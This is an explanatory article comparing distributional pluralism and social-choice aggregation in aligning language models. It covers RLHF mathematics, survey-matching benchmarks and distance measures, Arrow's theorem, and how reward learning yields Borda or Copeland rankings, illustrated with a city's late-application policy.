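# Distributional pluralism and social-choice aggregation as routes from diverse opinions to decisions

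## The two approaches and what counts as decision power

Distributional pluralism and social-choice aggregation are two ways of dealing with disagreement about how an AI system should answer or act. Both begin with evidence of what many people think. A developer who aims at distributional pluralism trains a language model to give each answer as often as a chosen group of people would give it. A developer who uses aggregation combines people's preferences into one outcome, using a rule chosen for its known mathematical properties. Aggregation borrows from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into collective decisions. The modern form of the theory goes back to Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s.

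In a hypothetical example, a city runs a language-model assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits. The assistant needs one rule for applications that arrive after the deadline: accept all of them (A), accept those that come with a reason (B), or refuse all of them (C). One hundred residents rank the three rules.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
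| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

These residents are the population, the people whose opinions the system should reflect or combine. The table is their preference profile, the record of how each person ranks the options. It also gives an opinion distribution, the share of the population that gives each possible answer to a question. When asked for their favourite rule, 40% of residents answer A, 25% B and 35% C.

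The first-choice shares hold less information than the table. For instance, they don't show that the 25 residents who favour B prefer C to A. If those residents had ranked the rules B, A, C instead, the shares would be the same. A method that uses only first-choice shares must therefore treat the two cases alike, while one that uses whole rankings may treat them differently.

### From comparisons to a policy

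A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. After "all", it gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so it continues with "all the" about 34% of the time (0.44 × 0.77). Multiplying the probabilities of successive words in this way gives the probability of a whole reply. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply to a given prompt, the text that a user enters.

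Developers adjust the policy after the model's initial training on large amounts of text. One of their main tools is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a function that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a model, alongside training on example answers and on tasks with checkable solutions.

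The mathematics of the last two steps determines what happens to disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual version, in which each response y has a score r(y) and a person prefers y to another response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. If there are only two responses and 60 of 100 people prefer the first, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

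The final step maximises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model's starting policy. In the ideal case the solution is simple:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(β × r(y))

The developer sets β, which controls how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring responses. If the two responses start out equally likely, a model trained with β = 1 produces them 60% and 40% of the time, matching the split in people's preferences. With the same preferences, the model's split becomes 88 to 12 at β = 5 and 98 to 2 at β = 10.

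Halpern and colleagues trace the difficulty to the standard method's assumption that the people who compare responses are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared judgment. This is reasonable when people disagree only by mistake. But when their values differ, giving each response a single score already determines whose view prevails and by how much, under a rule the developer may never have chosen.

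### Reproducing a population's answers

One way to handle this problem is to keep the disagreement in the model's output. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely as that population to give each response to a given prompt. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of a city that asks whether to expand its car-free streets. If 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in the same proportions.

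Sorensen and colleagues define two other kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which here means all three positions on the streets. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as that of people with limited mobility.

The phrase "with respect to a population" is important to the definition because a model can match a population as a whole while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second favour an option. A model that gives 20% when asked to answer for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but it is still distributionally pluralistic with respect to the combined population because it matches the overall figure of 50% exactly.

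Sorensen and colleagues intend matching mainly for uses in which a model stands in for a population, such as testing a survey before running it. They doubt that it suits customer support, where an organisation needs controlled behaviour, and they ask whose opinions a general-purpose assistant would match. A benefits office has a more obvious population to match than a worldwide chatbot, but like customer support, it needs predictable answers.

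Sorensen and colleagues also suspect that ordinary alignment training works against this kind of pluralism, because initial training rewards a model for reproducing how often people write different things, while later training rewards it for what people prefer. In their tests on multinational opinion questions, the distance between the answers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model and those of US respondents rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. The distance also rose for nearly all the other models they tested. They tested only a few models, which are now old, and present the result as a hypothesis with initial support. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers audit the mismatch but few try to reduce it through training.

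### Combining preferences by a rule

An aggregation rule is a function that turns a preference profile into one option, a ranking of the options or a lottery over them. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that even a function that always returns the favourite of the first person on the list satisfies this definition. Social choice theorists therefore judge rules by axioms, which are properties they require a rule to have. Unanimity is the least controversial: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule does not rank the second above the first. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when two people swap ballots, which excludes the rule that always returns the first person's favourite.

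In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should use social choice theory. They argue that RLHF already combines different people's judgments, but in an opaque way, and that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and by what rule the system combines it. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make systems fairer, reduce oversights and lead to wider acceptance.

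The most direct social-choice proposal changes one step of RLHF. In the simple version of RLHF, one person ranks a set of responses to each prompt. Under the proposal, a jury would rank the same responses, an explicit aggregation rule would merge the rankings, and the reward model would be trained on the result. A second design trains a model to predict how people with various characteristics would rate a response, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample. A more radical design drops the later training. For each user query, the system generates many candidate responses, simulates a vote using people's predicted preferences, and returns the winner.

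One objection is that a group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. A majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Conitzer and colleagues reasonably reply that social choice theory is where such problems are best understood, but the theory alone does not determine which rule to use. In their example, three established rules applied to the same 23 rankings each put a different option first.

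Halpern and colleagues point out two complications that an ordinary election lacks. First, nobody can rank every possible response to every possible prompt, so a model must extrapolate from a few comparisons by a few people. Second, users interact with the policy, and the policy may violate an axiom even if the reward model used to train it satisfies that axiom. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to check the policy as well as the reward model.

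Wu and Bodhwani treat aggregation rules as alternatives to distribution matching, because representing disagreement accurately does not determine what a system should do about it.

### Descriptions, decisions and lotteries

In the city's case, the numbers 40, 25 and 35 can describe residents' opinions or set the odds of a lottery. As a description, they show how residents' first choices are divided among rules A, B and C. The description may be accurate or inaccurate, but it doesn't commit the city to any rule. The city makes a decision when it adopts one rule, say B, which then applies to every late applicant. An official could use the same numbers to make that decision by lottery, putting 100 slips in a box, 40 marked A, 25 marked B and 35 marked C, and promising to adopt whichever rule is drawn. The numbers are then each rule's percentage chance of being adopted.

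A distributionally pluralistic model is easy to misread because it draws each answer at random, while its accuracy depends on how well its answers as a whole describe public opinion. A researcher who asks it the same question 10,000 times and counts the answers gets an estimate of that opinion. But an applicant asks only once, and if the model replies that the city refuses late applications, the applicant may well give up. For that person, a single draw has worked as a decision. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes a related distinction between the overall distribution of outputs, which definitions of distributional pluralism evaluate, and the individual responses that users encounter in a conversation.

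A model can also describe disagreement without any randomness. It could tell every applicant that 40% of residents favour accepting all late applications, 25% favour accepting only those with a reason, and 35% favour refusing them all. This reply is accurate, but a model that always gives it is not distributionally pluralistic about which rule to adopt, because each resident names a single rule when asked for a favourite.

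Aggregation rules can also produce lotteries, as the matching approach does. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theorists have studied many rules that output probabilities, and that people can rank individual responses even when the rule returns a lottery over them. The probabilities in such a lottery may or may not equal each response's share of first choices.

### Power and getting what one wants

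An office worker wants the heating in her shared office turned down. The building manager turns it down to save money, without asking anyone. The worker gets what she wants, but the manager would have turned it down even if she had wanted more heat.

Her case is an example of correspondence, which is agreement between an outcome and what a person wants, whatever caused the outcome. Decision power is the ability of a person or group to change an outcome, or its probability, by changing their input. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss an older version of this distinction by the political theorist Brian Barry. He defined luck as the probability of "getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as how much trying increases that probability. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than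 Costa Rica, but this does not make it more powerful.

A person or group has decision power if changing their input, while everyone else's stays fixed, would change the decision or its probability. Kolodny (2019), in *What, If Anything, Is Wrong with Gerrymandering?*, similarly defines a decisive vote as one that would have changed the outcome had it been different. Including probability extends the test to lotteries. A group that raises the chance of option A by one percentage point has had an effect, even if the draw lands on option C.

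By that standard most voters in most elections are not decisive, but it would be odd to conclude that they have no power. Kolodny instead considers a person's opportunity to be decisive, meaning how often their vote would decide the matter if every pattern of other votes were equally likely. Barry similarly tied power to how much opposition a person could overcome. A voter on the losing side may therefore have as much power as one on the winning side, even though the decision corresponds less to what they chose.

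Bachmann and colleagues apply this to AI by treating a whole system as a function of the user's request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the answer. Neither equal treatment nor varied answers are evidence that stakeholders have power. A system that ignores all stakeholders treats them equally, so it satisfies anonymity. And because most AI systems' output is partly random, their answers can vary widely even when no stakeholder has had any input. Suppose the city bought a model that happened to answer 40% A, 25% B and 35% C because of text its makers had collected years earlier. Its answers would match residents' opinions exactly, but no resident could change those answers by changing their mind.

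Lukes and Haglund distrust the line between power and luck. When a group gets what it wants year after year, they argue, chance is a poor explanation. Business owners, for example, constrain governments simply by running their businesses, because politicians depend on how the economy performs. Powerful people can also shape the options and control the agenda before any open conflict arises. Decision power as defined here is narrower, covering only what people can change through their input once the options and the rule are in place. It therefore excludes the power that someone in the city had to limit the list to three rules before any resident ranked anything.

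## Matching a model's answers to a population's opinions

Suppose the city wants its assistant to answer the question about late applications as residents would, giving A 40% of the time, B 25% and C 35%. The developers must choose a population and find out how often its members give each answer. They must then measure how often the model gives each answer and adjust the model until the two distributions match. The city can ask its hundred residents, but most developers depend on surveys that someone else ran for another purpose.

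### Choosing a population and a survey

A general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match, and one set of answers can't match two populations that differ. On the questions that Sorensen and colleagues used, the answers of US and Japanese respondents were 0.26 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. A model that gives everyone the same answers must be at least 0.13 away from one of the two countries, because its distances from them must add up to at least 0.26. The usual remedy is to name a population in the prompt, such as people living in Japan, and compare the model's answers with that population's, but someone still has to decide which population to name.

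Much of the research draws on two collections of survey questions. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues assembled in 2023, contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a long-running US survey by the Pew Research Center. One question asks what priority the federal government should give to education spending if it wants to improve life for future generations. Among respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Each option has a numerical position, so researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from the respondents' answers.

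GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues released in the same year, covers many countries and takes its questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a version with 2,088 questions, 131 countries and 28,763 question-country pairs.

The survey shares are estimates. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a precise-looking figure for a small group may be mostly sampling noise, and that translation can create apparent differences between countries. Surveys also go out of date, and a model trained to match one will keep giving the old answers until someone retrains it on a new survey.

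### Reading the model's answers

On a multiple-choice question, a developer can look up the probability that the model gives to each option's letter as its next word. This is quick, but the order and labels of the options affect the result. For this reason, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses repeated sampling, which means asking the question many times and counting the answers. Sampling comes closest to what users encounter, but it needs many queries because five samples, for instance, can only give shares in steps of 20 percentage points.

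A developer can also ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. Grief-Albert and colleagues call this ability "estimation", and they call the ability to reproduce those percentages in sampled answers "emulation". Distributional pluralism requires emulation, which a model can lack even if it is good at estimation.

### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For distributions P and Q, it is half the sum of the differences between their shares:

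TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Wasserstein distance also counts how far each answer would have to move, which makes sense when the options have an order. The city's options run from lenient to strict, so moving an answer from A to B costs one step and moving it from A to C costs two. With K equally spaced options, the distance is

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k = 1 to K − 1

where F(k) is the combined share of the first k options. Here are two hypothetical models that both answer A too often:

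| | A | B | C | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40% | 25% | 35% | | |
| Model 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both models misplace 10% of their answers, but Model 1 has turned refusals into unconditional acceptances, while Model 2 has only dropped the demand for a reason. Wasserstein distance is therefore larger for Model 1, while total variation is the same for both. Studies of GlobalOpinionQA often use Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and, like total variation, ignores the order of the options.

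Some researchers divide Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and others don't, so a reported distance means little without a reference point. A common reference point is the score of a uniform distribution, which gives every option the same probability.

A small distance can also hide an omission. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70, 20 and 10 over three answers, and a model splits 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. They recommend checking rare answers separately. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when groups are pooled, as when a model swaps the opinions of two equally large groups. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this by computing total variation for every group on every question before averaging.

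### How models score before distribution training

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models, which have had only initial training on text, with finished versions of the same models. They asked the models for the answers that the US public and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, would give to 59 Pew questions about the economy. To test emulation, they had each model reply in its own words and used another model to sort the replies into the survey's options. The table gives average Wasserstein distances. Spreading answers evenly across the options scores 0.582.

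| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, finished | Stated, base | Stated, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Sampled answers from two of the three finished models were further from public opinion than an even spread across the answer options would be, but both models did much better when they stated percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on stated percentages, scored best at 0.267. It is not known whether the gap between stating and sampling persists in the most capable models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

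In an earlier study, by contrast, sampled answers came closer than stated percentages. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were offensive or abusive. On texts about Brexit, the total variation distance from the annotators' answers was 0.36 for the model's stated percentages and 0.12 or 0.13 for its sampled answers. Most of the gap came from texts on which all annotators agreed but the stated percentages implied disagreement. The study tested one old model on yes-or-no questions, with only a few annotators each. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on three surveys and found that stated percentages usually came closest. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, its five main models averaged 80 for stated percentages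 and 64 for repeated sampling.

The narrowing of sampled answers has been a concern since at least 2023. In 2024 tests by Sorensen and colleagues, alignment training moved Llama 2 further from US opinion, with similar results for Japan and Germany. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, offered a more favourable explanation. They asked the base and chat versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 434 controversial questions, drew five answers to each, and sorted the answers by stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its answers to a given question varied less. Content that appeared only in a base model's reply was usually of little use.

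So alignment training had made the model less distributionally pluralistic but more Overton-pluralistic. A person who wants to understand a controversy may well prefer the chat model, but it is a poor stand-in for survey respondents, who have to pick an option.

More recent work has found a loss that this explanation doesn't cover. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each reflecting one side of a cultural divide such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side, then tested them on new questions. With ordinary training on example answers, the models soon chose the trained side almost every time. With more training, they also got worse at taking the other side when told to.

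Mostly, the models could no longer tell which action belonged to the other side. Training them further on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers largely unchanged. Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided training and caution that deployed models go through a more varied process. Still, the result matters because the remedy of naming a population in the prompt works only if the model can still answer for that population.

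### Training on survey shares

The standard way to train a model towards an opinion distribution is to minimise cross-entropy. If p(y) is the share of people who give answer y and q(y) is the model's probability of giving it, the loss on one question is

L = −Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The first sum on the right depends only on the survey shares, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when q = p. This follows because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the survey shares. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

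For the city's question, a model that answers 40%, 25% and 35% has a loss of 1.08. A vaguer model that spreads its answers evenly has a loss of only 1.10, while an overconfident model that answers A 90% of the time and splits the rest equally has a loss of 1.84.

If the developers record only the most popular answer, A, as the target, then p(A) = 1, and the same loss is lowest when the model always answers A. With RLHF, the final split between answers also depends on how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring responses.

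Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that matches a population perfectly also reproduces its harmful views as often as people hold them. Distance measures can't detect this, because a model that gives a hateful answer 10% of the time scores perfectly if 10% of people do the same, so testers have to read the answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to a range of reasonable answers, which means developers have to decide what counts as reasonable. The restriction also makes the match worse. If developers remove an answer that 10% of people give and scale up the rest in proportion, the model ends up 0.10 from the real population in total variation.

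### Results on new questions

The mathematics guarantees nothing about questions outside the training data. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo tested a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on such questions. Jo trained it on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, used 15% to choose the best version and kept 15% for the final test.

Before training, the model's mean Wasserstein distance from the survey was 0.22. Jo first tried adjusting its temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when raised and more concentrated when lowered. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the true answers to that question, which makes the model unnecessary. Temperature also can't change the order of the options.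 If the model gives refusal a higher probability than acceptance, but more of the public chooses acceptance, no temperature will correct the order.

Training on survey shares brought the distance to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions. The model did nearly as well on the test questions, whose answers it had never seen, as the per-question adjustment did using the answers.

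Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, obtained similar gains with models of up to 70 billion parameters. They trained on 3,229 Pew questions, with separate answer shares for 22 groups of Americans, and tested on OpinionQA questions from other rounds of the survey. For Llama 3 70B, training reduced the average distance from 0.138, with the best simple prompt, to 0.094. An even spread across the answer options scores 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents scores 0.031. If 0.031 is taken as a realistic floor, training removed about two-fifths of the avoidable error. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096.

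More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. Smaller models got about three-quarters of their total improvement from a quarter of the data. Suh and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model would need 25 times as much data as they had to reach 0.07.

Jo also trained the small model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Training on almost any topic brought it closer to public opinion on the rest. The largest gains were on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture surrounding technology after training on attitudes towards technology companies. This is encouraging for developers who can't survey people about everything, although many of the topics overlap.

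After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most of the subjects Jo reported from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that learning to spread probability over the letters A to D interfered with picking the one correct letter. The model's replies to ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke, showed no clear change.

Kambhatla and colleagues tried an easier method that doesn't change the model. They fitted a regression to predict the share of people who chose an option from the model's share for it, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. This raised the match by 16.3 points on average, and one to ten example questions were often enough. The correction gives a better estimate of public opinion, but users of the model would still get the same answers.

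### Groups within the population

Even when a model's answers are close to those of a whole population, they may understate or exaggerate the differences between groups within it. To check, researchers compare the distances between groups in the model's answers with those in the survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size. Finished models roughly doubled them, which suggests that they produced stereotypes of Republicans or the very liberal.

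Corrections that improve the average match can worsen the match for particular groups. Kambhatla and colleagues used one regression for all groups, and on questions about science and health it raised the average match for Central Africa from 69.7 to 81.1. For Australia and New Zealand, which the models had already matched well, the score fell from 85.6 to 82.6. The researchers suggest that fitting a separate correction for each group would do better, but they did not test this.

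Suh and colleagues gave each group the same number of training examples. For their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this removed between 38% and 54% of the avoidable error in each of the 22 groups. It helped about as much with age groups that were absent from the training data. But equal numbers of examples don't fix poor survey data, and dividing respondents into finer groups leaves fewer people to base each figure on. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report group sizes and margins of uncertainty along with the scores.

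### Questions without fixed options

Chatbot users rarely choose from a list, and for most open questions nobody has recorded how often people give each answer. Jo used a rare exception, a collection of 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*. For each question, 100 people had answered in their own words. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

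An answer may now take several words or parts of words, so Jo applied the cross-entropy loss to each of these and gave extra weight to the first, which determines what can follow. Jo trained the model on only 10% of the questions because computing power was limited. To test the model, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups with the survey.

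Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions by 0.07, to 0.67, which is still a poor match. On 20% of questions, the trained model still produced no answer that matched the survey, down from about 30% before training.

The training also damaged the model's creative writing. About a third of its short stories broke off early, and its jokes had a setup but no punchline, though it started a wider variety of jokes. Jo points out that the training answers were very short and taught the model to stop early, so the damage may come more from their format than from the attempt to match a distribution. This version of the model improved on MMLU.

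Dierking and colleagues propose setting targets for stances instead of individual replies. The developer specifies how often each stance should appear, say 40% for accepting all late applications, and another model judges which stance a reply takes. Training then maximises the usual reward while keeping the frequency of each stance near its target. The researchers prove that this changes the balance between stances but leaves the relative probabilities of replies within each stance the same as under ordinary RLHF. The assistant could therefore learn to write clear and polite replies without drifting towards one rule. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the model's stances on another closer to the target.

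This avoids having to count every possible wording, but the method still needs target shares. It works equally well whether those shares come from a survey or the developer made them up.

### Estimating opinions without a survey

Some methods try to infer a population's answers from other information. Feng and colleagues introduced one such method, Modular Pluralism, in 2024. It trains several small models, each on texts from a different community. Each model generates a comment on the question from its community's point of view, and a larger model combines the comments. Jo objects that the method assumes each small model represents its community well, which is hard to check.

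A method can get better at naming a population's most popular answer and still badly misjudge how many people disagree with it. When Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism on OpinionQA, it misidentified the most popular answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for simple prompting. But its predicted distribution of answers was much further from the population's than an even spread was, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.285 versus 0.178 for the even spread.

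*Demographic Pluralism* builds an estimate from census-style statistics, with no opinion data and no further training. The method always includes age and gender, and a language model picks which of education, religion and ethnicity also matter for a given question and country. The system then forms every combination of these characteristics and multiplies the national shares to estimate each group's size. For example, if half the population are women and 30% of people have degrees, it assumes that women with degrees make up 15%, whatever the true figure. A language model removes implausible combinations.

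For each remaining group, a model writes a typical profile and several different perspectives that people in the group might hold. The system reads the answer probabilities for each perspective, averages them within the group, and then averages across groups.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with others on questions that were not used to train any of them. One of the others, from Cao and colleagues (2025), trains the model directly on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. The figures are Jensen-Shannon distances, so lower is better.

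| Model | Naming the country | Modular Pluralism | Training on survey shares | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.327 | 0.305 | 0.217 | 0.292 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.417 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.394 | 0.308 | 0.539 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.406 | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism performed best on three of the four models, and its results varied much less between models than those of training on survey shares. But training on survey shares produced the best single result, with Mistral. It also made Qwen2.5 perform worse than naming the country did, which looks more like a problem with the training than with the surveys. All four models are small by current standards.

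Generating several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average distance for groups from 0.381 to 0.267. Wu and colleagues checked this against the records of individual survey respondents, which covered 79% of the groups. The improvement for whole countries was similar, so the country-level improvement did not come merely from errors cancelling out across groups.

The choice of weights is harder to defend. Giving every group equal weight matched national opinion slightly better than weighting groups by size, although national opinion is by definition weighted by size. Wu and colleagues found that the method tended to make larger errors for larger groups, so equal weights limited the effect of those errors. This is a reasonable way to reduce error, but it gives a member of a small group more influence on the estimate than a member of a large one. That influence is only nominal,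 since the opinions come from a language model and no member of either group has stated one. Wu and colleagues say that the estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

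## Aggregating preferences into one choice

A model that matches the distribution of residents' opinions gives three different answers about late applications, but the city needs a single policy. Aggregating the residents' rankings can produce one, though the result depends on the method the city uses. Arrow's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions all at once.

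### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine people's rankings while meeting a few mild conditions. In its standard form, his theorem concerns a finite group of people who rank at least three options. No rule can turn every possible preference profile into a collective ranking, with or without ties, and satisfy all of these axioms:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts the first above the second. (The looser definition used so far would also allow a tie.)
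- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Counting first choices, for example, violates independence. In the city's case, A (accept all late applications) leads B (accept those with a reason) by 40 first choices to 25. Suppose the 35 residents who favour C (refuse all) moved it to the bottom of their rankings. B would become their first choice and lead A by 60 to 40. The order of A and B would reverse, although nobody had changed how they rank A against B.

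The theorem makes the strong requirement that a rule work for every possible profile. The city's options run from lenient to strict, and no resident ranks the middle one last. If profiles always looked like this, ranking the three options by majority vote on each pair would satisfy all the axioms, ties aside. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use how strongly people feel, or rules that return a lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that the maximal lottery is the only rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to chance.

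### The city's residents under four rules

Of the hundred residents, 40 rank the options A > B > C, 35 rank them C > B > A, and 25 rank them B > C > A. In pairwise votes, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, while C beats A by 60 to 40. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 40 | 25 | 35 | A |
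| Borda count (points) | 80 | 125 | 95 | B |
| Copeland (pairwise votes won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Maximal lottery (probability) | 0% | 100% | 0% | B |

Plurality elects the option that 60 residents rank last. Under the Borda count, each resident gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it receives in its pairwise contests, so B's 125 points are its 60 votes against A plus its 65 against C. A developer can therefore compute Borda scores from pairwise comparisons, without seeing a full ranking.

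If the 25 residents who favour B had ranked A second instead of C, A would have 105 Borda points and C 70, but B would still win.

### How reward learning produces a Borda ranking

A developer who uses RLHF may not think of it as holding a vote, but fitting a reward model to people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count under ideal conditions. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Take one prompt, and suppose that the responses in each comparison come independently from a distribution D. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer response y to response z. Assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score at all. Training then minimises

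L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. For a single pair, write t for the gap r(y) − r(z) and P for P(y ≻ z). The pair contributes −P log σ(t) − (1 − P) log σ(−t) to the loss, and the slope of this expression with respect to t is σ(t) − P. So training widens the gap when the model predicts too few wins for y, and narrows it when the model predicts too many. Each response takes part in many pairs, which may pull its score in different directions. At the minimum, these pulls cancel out:

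Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z)

On the right is the probability that y wins against a randomly drawn response, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. On the left is the win rate that the model predicts for y. (A comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win on both sides.)

The left side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)) is the same function for every response. Since σ always increases, so does f, and ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

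For the city's residents, if each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.20 for C and 0.61 for B. The fitted model's prediction for each pair is off by about five percentage points. For instance, it predicts that B beats A 65% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, when the true figures are 60% and 65%. But it gets each option's average win rate right, as the equation requires.

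The final step of RLHF turns these scores into a policy. If the three answers start out equally likely, a model trained with β = 1 gives A 25% of the time, B 45% and C 30%. With β = 10, it gives B 98% of the time. Neither policy matches the residents' first choices. If the answers start out with unequal probabilities, the Borda winner's probability grows by the largest factor, but the answer may still be rare if it started out very rare.

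Borda favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrow majority loves. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual complaint that bland answers beat distinctive ones. A majority's first choice can also lose. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people like blue best.

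Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from this population. After RLHF, the model almost always answered red. RLHF on comparisons without green produced a model that almost always answered blue. The people were simulated and the answers were single words, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real preferences follow this pattern.

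### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Many developers ask several people about the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's preference, treating the minority's votes as noise. In the proof above, P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 if most people prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. The right side of the equation becomes the share of other responses that y beats by majority vote, and ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule.

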